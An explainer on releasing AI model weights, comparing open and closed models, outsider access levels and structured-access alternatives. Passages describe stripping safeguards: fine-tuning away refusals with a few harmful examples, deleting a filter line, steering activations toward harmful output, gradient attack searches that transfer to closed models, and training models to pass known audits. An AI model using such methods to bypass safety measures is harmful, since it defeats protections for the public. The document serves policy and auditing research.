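# The benefits of releasing AI model weights, and which of them can be had by other means

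## What is shared when a model is released, and what release is said to achieve

Openly releasing an AI model means publishing its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output, so that anyone can download the model and run it. Some companies publish the weights of their best models, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. Supporters of open release say it speeds up research, spreads influence over AI beyond a few companies and lets outsiders test developers' claims. Many sceptics share those aims but think outsiders could get much of the same benefit while the weights stay private.

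### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model works on text cut into short pieces called tokens. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities mostly by multiplying and adding, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by.

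The weights start out more or less random and are set by training. A training program feeds the model a huge amount of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers then train the model further on examples and human ratings, which teaches it to answer questions helpfully and refuse some requests.

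Running a finished model leaves its weights unchanged and takes far less computing power than training did. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour or skills by training the finished weights a little longer on a small, chosen set of examples, such as legal contracts or text in a language the model handles badly. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do this without asking the developer.

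### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

Weights are one of several things a developer can release separately. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, distinguish them from the architecture (the code that specifies the model's structure), the inference code that runs the model, the training code and the training data. For most users the weights matter most. A programmer who has the weights and the architecture can write the inference code, but someone with all the code and no weights would have to repeat the training. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model in 2023 at 10 to 100 million dollars.

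An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer withholds everything else. A current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with its weights, its training code and adequate information about its training data, under terms that let people use, study, change and share it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes one such model, a Swiss national model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code. Such releases are rare. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, which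 certifies open-source software licences, and found none that came with the data recipe the definition requires.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's services. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, use it through an app or an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to a model running on someone else's computers.

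Many writers say "open source" for anything downloadable. Seger and colleagues do so knowingly, and their argument is therefore about open-weight models.

### Three benefits and five properties

Seger and colleagues group the case for open release under three benefits. The first is external evaluation, because people outside the company can look for flaws and dangerous abilities without relying on the developer's word. The second is faster progress, because more people can build on the same model. The third is distributed control, because a model that anyone can download and alter leaves fewer decisions with a handful of firms.

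All three come from experience with open-source software, and Seger and colleagues doubt that this experience fully applies to AI models. Programmers who find a bug in open software can often fix it quickly. Flaws in a large model take long and expensive research to find and are seldom easy to fix, and nobody can make people who have copies install a fix. Seger and colleagues conclude that open release has brought large net benefits so far, but that some highly capable models in the near future will carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They argue that developers should not release those models openly, at least not at first, though release may become safe later as society's defences improve. In the meantime, they recommend gradual release, special access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight of decisions about AI.

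That recommendation depends on two claims. The first is that the risks grow with capability, and the second is that other arrangements can provide a good part of the benefits of open release. Seger and colleagues concede that these arrangements have shortcomings of their own. If the second claim is wrong, someone could fully accept the first and still think that withholding weights deprives the public of a great deal.

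Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, went a step further back and asked which features of open-weight models produce the benefits and the risks. They found five:

- Access is broader, since any restriction on who may use the model is hard to enforce once the file is in circulation.
- Customisability is greater. Holders of the weights can fine-tune the model, compress it or cut parts out of it, while closed developers permit fewer changes and charge for them.
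- People can adapt and run the model locally, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential records to another company.
- Release is irreversible. The developer can stop hosting the file but cannot recall the copies.
- Monitoring is weak, because the developer does not normally see what people do with the model and so cannot moderate it.

The last two also have benefits. If nobody can recall a copy, a scientist can run it again in five years, whereas Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers have undermined the reproducibility of research by regularly retiring models. A developer who cannot monitor how a model is used also cannot see the patient records someone enters into it. This complicates the search for substitutes, because some of what makes release dangerous is also what certain users want from it.

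Kapoor and colleagues derive a somewhat longer list of benefits from these properties than Seger does. Besides science, transparency and innovation, they include letting more people decide what a model may do. The developer of a closed model decides this alone, which hinders some research. For example, one group that wanted to simulate human behaviour on social platforms, including toxic posts, needed a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues also expect customised models to behave less alike, so that the same flaw is less likely to appear in every product at once.

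They are careful to say what weights do not supply. Researchers need the training data to trace a model's biases to their origin, or to check whether the model had already seen the questions in a test it passed. They also cannot tell from the weights how much labour or energy went into a model. Open-weight developers lack the logs of user conversations that closed developers use to learn what to improve. And weights are of little use to people without the machines to run them. This limit has tightened since 2023, when Seger and colleagues described weight files as usually smaller than 256 gigabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new Kimi as a "3T-class" model, which means it has roughly three trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up about three terabytes.

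### The claims in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, which came close to the best American systems. The company soon made it free to download. Reports followed that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

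The signatories' first argument is economic. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without training one or paying top prices for every task, and can keep the most powerful systems for the problems that need them. The signatories also expect open weights to create competition among model developers, chip makers, cloud providers and application builders. They say customers can keep their own data, adapt the model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. On safety, they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, while a published model lets many teams find weaknesses and build safeguards. They also hold that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They grant that modified copies of a released model are hard to trace or reverse.

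Early reports disagree about who signed because the list grew. The State of AI, a news site, counted 25 signatures on the first day. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August and described OpenAI as a later signer. A day later, Microsoft counted more than 270. The published list includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not Anthropic.

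Most signatories have money at stake, and *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes several cases. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models, and those people may become more important customers as the big laboratories design their own chips. Replit, which builds its coding product on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models would "apply some price pressure". OpenAI sells closed models, but it may fear a government that decides which models a company can offer. Anthropic did not sign, which also fits its interests because it makes its money selling access to closed models.

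Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded much of the letter's argument. He said that Anthropic opposes a ban, considers open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agrees that open weights widen access, give customers control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. But he rejects two of the safety claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, designing a pathogen may take far less time than protecting a population from it. He wants testing before release to settle such questions.

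The letter contains no measurements that would settle them. The signatories also compare open weights only with closed models as companies now sell them, not with a closed model that independent researchers could examine in depth under an agreement. Against such a model, open weights might keep only some of the advantages the signatories describe.

A fuller list of benefits came in November 2026 from Concordia AI, a social enterprise in AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort the benefits into four groups:

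| Benefit | What Tse and colleagues put under it |
| --- | --- |
| Transparency and oversight | Independent audits; a wider pool of evaluators; test attacks with the tools that real attackers would use |
| AI research | Study of model internals; replication of results; cumulative work by less wealthy groups |
| Adoption and innovation | Cyber defence on one's own machines; cheaper development; private and offline use; adaptation to neglected languages |
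| Diffusion of power and benefits | More competition; participation by developing regions; more people with influence over how AI is governed |

The first two groups and the last correspond closely to Seger's three benefits. The third reflects a shift in emphasis since 2023 from people who study models to people who use them for ordinary work. Tse and colleagues admit that weights alone do not let anyone repeat a model's training from start to finish. They also write that the benefits alone are not enough to determine whether a developer should release a given model.

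### Why people look for alternatives

People look for alternatives to releasing weights because release cannot be undone and those who download a model can remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Seger and colleagues note that deleting one line of code disabled the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Other safeguards are refusals learned in training and stored in the weights, and fine-tuning can erase those. Kapoor and colleagues observe that customers who fine-tune a closed model can cause similar problems, but its developer can inspect the training examples and cut off access. One altered copy of a released model can spread to any number of users. Hardware is still an obstacle to using the largest models, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger to come mainly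 from well-funded groups.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How much a released model can offer depends partly on how good it is. Analysts usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. They take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first publicly available closed model that scored as high, and count the days between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated the lag on 3 December with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the estimate. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Two correct estimates for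 the same model can therefore differ by weeks if they are made on different dates.

Other groups use other tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index and collects narrower results in *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's separate index for cybersecurity. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also run their own tests.

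| Estimate | Open-weight model | What the test measures | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the leading American model | General ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models as a group | Length of the tasks a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
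| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models as a group | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, from June 2026 | Cybersecurity, short tasks and long exercises | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |

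Nearly all of these estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind closed ones, with the best open-weight model near the low end of that range on general ability. Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models lag further in cybersecurity than in general ability, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to any single figure because it doesn't show which abilities a model has and which it lacks.

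The true gap is probably wider than the general indices suggest. *How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two, though part of the difference may come from outside hosting companies that run open-weight models badly. Raschka adds that laboratories may reach a given score with unreleased models well before the public sees that score.

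How much a few months' delay matters depends on the user. An older model is enough for a clinic that wants to summarise its notes offline, but not for a researcher who wants to study a behaviour that appears only in the newest models.

### The comparison that matters

Most lists of benefits count everything that people do with released weights. That overstates what the release itself achieved, because some of those people would have managed without it. The benefit that open weights can properly claim is a difference:

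*benefit owed to open weights = benefit under open release − benefit under the best realistic alternative*

Suppose fifty research groups study the internal workings of a released model, and forty of them could have done the same work through an interface that the developer monitors. Open release then made possible only the work of the other ten, though it may also have saved the forty some time and trouble.

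The best realistic alternative may be better than anything developers offer today, so the poor quality of current access programmes does not prove that a benefit needs open weights. But somebody has to be able and willing to run that alternative, and its ordinary drawbacks count against it: application forms, refusals, and the developer's power to change the terms or shut the service down. Open release should be judged just as realistically. If twenty of the fifty groups cannot afford the machines to run a three-trillion-weight model, they gain nothing from the download, and a well-run interface might serve them better.

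## What each level of access lets an outsider do

Whether a closed model could replace an open one depends on how much access the outsider's work requires. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access with three terms from software testing. Black-box access lets an outsider send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, and white-box access gives full use of all of them.

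Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn against treating these levels of access too literally as rungs on a ladder. Usefulness does not rise evenly with access, and someone with one kind of access can sometimes work out what another kind would have shown.

### Sampling outputs

The outsider sends a prompt and gets text back. The program that picks each token usually picks at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An API lets the outsider send prompts automatically and collect thousands of answers.

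Sampling is enough to learn what a model commonly does, such as how many exam questions it gets right or how often it refuses a request. It is a poor way to study rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent samples all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once, that figure has to fall to 0.05, which requires

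*n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p*

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs about 300 samples if the model fails once in a hundred answers, and about three million if it fails once in a million. At 300 tokens an answer, three million answers come to 900 million tokens, and a person or another model has to check them all. A tester who draws 10,000 answers and sees no failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A service that receives a million such requests a day could still fail up to 300 times daily.

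Some models give harmful answers so rarely that the failures appear only after many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass their refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

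Sampling does not reveal why a model gave an answer. It may not even reveal which part of a product produced a refusal, since a separate filter may have blocked the model's answer.

### Reading log-probabilities

Some APIs also return the probabilities behind the text, in the form of logarithms. In the most useful version, the outsider sends a prompt together with a possible answer and gets back a log-probability for every token of that answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, so the logarithms add up:

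*log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + … + log P(last token, given all earlier ones)*

Each token's probability is also conditional on the prompt. Suppose an answer has five tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms are −2.30, −3.00, −3.91, −2.30 and −2.30, which add up to −13.8, the logarithm of one in a million. The model processes all five positions in a single pass, so a tester can measure the answer's probability with one request. By sampling, the tester would need about three million answers to have a good chance of seeing this one once.

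But the result covers only that exact text. A model can word dangerous instructions in countless ways, each with its own probability, and the probability that it gives them at all is the sum over every wording. A tester can add up the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes", but not those of every way to word a recipe. Testing is harder still when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning that came before it.

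In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had two ways to measure how likely a model was to give dangerous chemical advice. They could compute the probability of one fixed sentence of advice in a single pass, but it might not reflect how likely the model was to give useful advice in other words. Repeated sampling measured that directly but took more computation. The single-pass probability was still valuable because it gave every query a graded score, while a single sample shows only whether the model gave the advice. The highest scores rose predictably as the number of queries grew. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their misuse forecasts.

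How much an outsider can do through an API depends on what it returns. In August 2023, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each position, and Anthropic's and Google's returned none (Bucknall and Trager 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). The top five are little help in estimating the probability of a rare answer, which usually contains at least one token outside them.

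### Fine-tuning through an interface

With fine-tuning access, the outsider sends the provider a file of example prompts and answers. The provider trains a copy of the model on them, keeps the weights on its own machines, and returns a name the outsider can use to query the copy.

Fine-tuning access lets an outsider test what a model could do after a little more training. A tester who can only sample a model's outputs cannot tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the information or has been trained not to give it. Fine-tuning can distinguish the two by removing the refusals. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

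An outsider who trains a model through a provider's interface cannot see what changed inside the model, and often does not know exactly how the provider ran the training. If two companies' models respond differently to training on the same file, the cause may be the models or the companies' settings. The provider can also reject the file, which is a problem for safety testers who use harmful examples on purpose. Most interfaces have offered only training on examples. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager found none that let outsiders define their own measure of error or train the model by scoring its answers.

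Researchers disagree on how to classify fine-tuning on one's own data. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access or something very close to it.

### Reading and changing activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes an input. A large model produces thousands of them for every token at every layer. The outsider sends a prompt and a list of layers to record, and gets back the activations from those layers. If the interface also allows changes, the outsider can send replacement values and get back the text the model writes using them.

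Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from a model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. By sampling the model's answers, the auditor can find cases of pandering but cannot show that there are none. If no probe could predict the user's politics from the activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to them, though a better probe might still succeed. Even if a probe did succeed, the model might not use that information in its answers. To test whether it does, the auditor has to change the activations that encode the user's politics and see whether the answers change.

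Activations also help outsiders estimate the probability of a whole class of answers, a problem that log-probabilities alone did not solve. To do this, Angell and colleagues made their models less safe by taking the difference between a model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples and adding a multiple of it while the model was writing. The altered model produced harmful answers far more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and averaged over all samples, counting harmless answers as zero. The average estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers. If one in five of the altered model's answers is harmful, and each of these is 2,000 times more likely under the altered model than under the original, the original model's estimated rate is 1/5 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000.

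With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The estimates matched those from plain sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times as many samples. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 plain samples per request, so the accuracy for much rarer answers is less certain. They also note that a special prompt or fine-tuning could produce the less safe model. In principle, an outsider would therefore not need activations if the API returned log-probabilities for any text under both versions.

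Other researchers have studied still rarer events, across many inputs instead of many answers to one input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fitted a statistical distribution to a model's activations and used it to calculate how often a given token would be the model's first choice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, split the rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine successive one-in-ten steps. They worked with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but only for single tokens and only on models with one, two or four layers. This work is still far from estimating how often a leading model gives dangerous advice.

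### Computing gradients

A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each part of a calculation would raise or lower a chosen score. Developers use gradients during training to adjust the weights. An outsider can use them to look for weaknesses by submitting an input and a score, such as the log-probability of a forbidden answer, and getting back how to change the input to raise that score.

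Using gradients to find attacks works best on images, where a program can adjust every pixel slightly. Words can't be changed gradually, so attackers of language models use gradients to shortlist promising token swaps and then test them. They can also change the model's activations directly, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger with any text. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. They value gradients partly because they help find different failures, such as those triggered by apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to type.

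An outsider can sometimes find attacks on a closed model by using a different model whose weights are open. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on an open-weight model. This works only if the two models share the weakness. Even with gradients from the closed model itself, a search that finds no attack does not prove that none exists.

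### Holding the weights

Someone who has downloaded the weights can do everything described so far, in any combination and with any code, without sending anything to the developer. They can also edit individual weights, run the model offline and keep the same version for as long as they like.

For testing alone, having the weights may offer only a small advantage over a very good interface. Casper and colleagues compare white-box access with an interface through which auditors could run any computation on a model but could not copy it. Every technique on their list that works with white-box access also works through the interface, except for copying the weights. This is true only in principle, because they describe designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem. If someone solves it, the main case for releasing weights will be what people gain from having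 their own copy.

A copy of the weights is useful only to someone who can run the model. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. A common type of accelerator, a chip built for this kind of calculation, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 13 accelerators, or 16 if they come in servers of eight. A model with three trillion weights, such as the new Kimi, needs at least 38. Storing each weight in half a byte halves the memory the weights need but usually reduces quality somewhat. The text being processed takes up additional memory.

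Fine-tuning a model can take far more memory than running it. A common method of training all the weights stores a gradient, two running averages and copies at different precisions for each weight, which takes about 16 bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights would then need about 16 terabytes, which would fill 200 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Other methods use less memory by training only a small set of added weights, but the full model still has to fit in memory.

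Policy researchers treat computing power as a separate need from access to a model. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists access and resources as distinct requirements for outside scrutiny, as does *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025). One academic told Bucknall and Trager that some projects were impossible without a practical way to fine-tune a closed model. The largest downloadable models were not a workable alternative, because fine-tuning them was too expensive and complicated.

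People without the hardware to run an open-weight model can pay a hosting company to run it for them. They then have only the access that the host's API provides, which may be no more than sampling. But they can still switch hosts, or rent machines and run the model themselves.

### Training data, code and checkpoints

The weights do not record how a model was trained. To study that, an outsider needs the training data (or at least a way to search it), the training code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Outsiders can use the data to trace biases, spot leaked test questions, and search for harmful material. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Checkpoints show when an ability appeared. With the code and settings, auditors do not have to rebuild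 a fine-tuning procedure that the developer may have spent weeks or months adjusting.

Access to the training data is independent of the other kinds of access. A developer could let outsiders search the data while keeping the weights private, and most open-weight developers do the opposite.

Without such information, researchers can draw badly mistaken conclusions. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human ratings. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the model had never had that training, so the explanation failed. One of their interviewees said that if a model does something worrying, a researcher without the training data cannot tell whether it copied the behaviour or arrived at it by generalising from something else. Even complete data and code may not settle such a question, since the surest test is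 to retrain the model on altered data, which few outsiders can afford for a large model.

### What researchers used and what they asked for

Bucknall and Trager classified 66 AI safety papers, collected in April 2023, and interviewed 12 researchers to find out which of these levels matter in practice. The table shows how the models studied in those papers were accessed.

| Research area | Own organisation's model | API | Downloaded model | Several ways |
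| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment (making models behave as intended) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (measuring abilities and safety) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (resisting attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In Bucknall and Trager's sample, no alignment paper used an API, and no interpretability paper relied on one alone. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, and the interpretability papers made the most use of model internals. The counts reflect the access researchers could get as well as the access they needed, since no major API in 2023 let anyone read activations. The sample also leans towards industry, because Bucknall and Trager started with the publications of five AI companies and research groups and added papers citing those publications.

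The interviews come closer to measuring what researchers need. Seven of the 12 researchers, all of them academics, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. Eight complained that they lacked information about the models, sometimes even which model an API was running. Those who evaluated models were the most content. They said that plenty of useful work needed only sampling, although collecting enough samples for a statistically sound result could be expensive. But one researcher said that for interpretability "you'd need everything".

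Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build research APIs that give approved researchers more access than customers get. The APIs would offer log-probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, sets of related models that differ in size or training, more information about each model, and continued access to old versions. They would not let researchers read or change activations, because Bucknall and Trager considered the internals sensitive and the methods immature. Interpretability was the largest group in their sample, with 25 of the 66 papers, so the proposed APIs would have done little for much of the work they surveyed.

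### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but not that there are none. They add that the auditor's choice of prompts shapes the result, and that a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. They also argue that a language model's explanation of its own decision often does not match how it reached that decision.

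*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to the strengths of black-box tests. They provide evidence about the system itself, not just its documentation, and they work whatever its internal design. Their results match how the system behaves in use, and they avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit but does not settle when auditors need more.

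The two positions are compatible, because a minimum can fall short of what is sufficient. How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. To learn whether a hiring tool scores women lower than equally qualified men, an auditor can submit thousands of matched applications and compare the scores. No number of queries can prove that a model will never help anyone build a weapon. White-box access would improve the evidence but could not yet prove it either, since Casper and colleagues themselves say that nobody has scaled a thorough analysis of a model's inner workings to large systems.

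The table gives the lowest level of access that suffices for each activity, assuming that the developer is willing to provide it.

| Activity | Lowest level that suffices | What else it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring common behaviour | Sampling | Enough queries for a reliable result |
| Trying hand-written attacks | Sampling | Skilled testers and permission to attack |
| Finding the probability of one exact text | Log-probabilities | An API that scores any text the user supplies |
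| Estimating how often a rare kind of answer occurs | Log-probabilities | A less safe version of the model, made by prompting, fine-tuning or changing activations |
| Finding abilities hidden behind refusals | Fine-tuning through an interface | A provider that accepts harmful examples |
| Testing whether a model uses a particular fact | Reading and changing activations | Methods that work on large models |
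| Searching for attacks with gradients | Gradients | Computing power for many passes |
| Running a model offline or keeping it indefinitely | Weights | At least 13 accelerators of 80 GB for a trillion one-byte weights |
| Tracing a behaviour to its source in training | Training data | Often, enough computing power to train again |
| Finding out when an ability appeared | Checkpoints, at least through an interface | Tests that suit early, weaker versions |

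## Ways to share a model without publishing its weights

Anyone who has a model's weights and the right computer can run the model, but they can also copy the weights and pass them on. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them its weights. Users would send requests to a model on the developer's machines. The developer would control who may use the model and for what, and would also stop users from altering or rebuilding it, since anyone who could retrain the model could remove the limits on its use.

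Shevlane thought that publishing only part of a model would not work, because people either have too little technical know-how to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text with what was published, but they could use the full model if they found substitute code online.

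People can inspect and modify open software, but early APIs let them do little of either. Shevlane suggested ways that cloud services might "recoup some of the advantages of open source software". A developer could fine-tune a model at a user's request after checking the proposed change. A researcher could upload a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. Trusted researchers could get an interface with deeper access to the model if they agreed not to share anything that would help others rebuild it.

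Restricted sharing is any way of letting chosen or monitored outsiders use a model without publishing its weights, and structured access is one form of it. Several of the forms that give the deepest access exist only as proposals, or only for models that anyone can already download.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer delays publishing some of the weights and sometimes never publishes them. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 in several sizes. In February 2019 it published only the smallest, because it believed a weaker model would write less convincing fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. At each stage, the public had full use of the sizes already released but could not use the others.

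Shevlane calls limiting model size a very imprecise control, because the small versions of GPT-2 were worse at harmless tasks too. Users could also modify those versions freely, so Shevlane does not count GPT-2's release as structured access.

A developer can also widen access to a model in stages. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) suggest running a model behind a closely monitored API for a sustained period when the evidence about its risks is unclear. The developer can then learn how people use the model while it can still be withdrawn. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that open-weight developers have a staged-release plan ready as their models grow more capable.

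If a staged release ends with publishing the large model's weights, the public gets all the benefits of open release, but later. If the developer stops before then, outsiders keep the small versions permanently but need some other arrangement to study the large one.

### Ordinary and research APIs

A customer of an ordinary API logs in and sends a prompt. The provider runs the model and sends back the answer, and may screen both the prompt and the answer. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can log it, limit the number of requests, change the rules and shut out people who break them. Shevlane describes how OpenAI controlled the use of GPT-3 this way. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

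*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reviewed six developers of closed models. Many of their APIs allowed sampling and fine-tuning, but researchers often could not access base models (versions without the later safety training), families of related models, or the filters around a model. Filters can change quickly, and customers cannot see them. The image generators DALL·E and Gemini each had a filter that added words to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse. Outsiders who measured bias in those pictures were measuring the combined effect of the model and the filter.

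The research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed would give approved researchers more access than customers get. Charnock and colleagues list further functions that a developer could offer without releasing the weights: a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse, checkpoints, the model's unedited reasoning, and a switch that turns the filters off. They class all of these as black-box access, because the user still sees only text. That access would be enough for some people who now download weights. For example, researchers who simulate toxic posts could use a helpful-only version behind a login.

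One drawback of a research API is that the company could serve a slightly different model through it than the one the public uses. Harrington and Vermeulen therefore advise testing products through the public interface.

In practice few outsiders get beyond text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

### Remote experiments on a model's internals

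To read or change activations, a researcher normally inserts code between the steps of a model's computation, which means running the model and the experiment together. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, found a way to separate them. NNsight is a programming tool for writing the experiment. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports, is a service that keeps large models loaded and ready. An experiment runs in four steps:

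1. The researcher writes ordinary code that names a part of the model and specifies what to read or change there. Nothing runs yet.
2. NNsight turns the code into a graph, which records the operations and the points where they connect to the model, and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the model on the researcher's text and carries out the extra operations at those points.
4. NDIF returns the values that the researcher marked for saving.

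In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three of its internal numbers to 10. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight can also compute gradients, alter weights and run training loops, so it gives researchers close to white-box access.

The changes last only for one run, so many people can share a single loaded copy. Larger models take longer to load, while sending an experiment to NDIF adds a roughly constant delay. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 66 billion weights, and the shared service saved time for those with about three billion or more.

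However, NDIF runs only models whose weights are already public. *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, from NDIF, lists Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and NDIF also hosts DeepSeek-R1 models. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service with the same design. Researchers who use these services don't have to provide their own hardware and engineering to run the models, but they don't gain access to any closed models.

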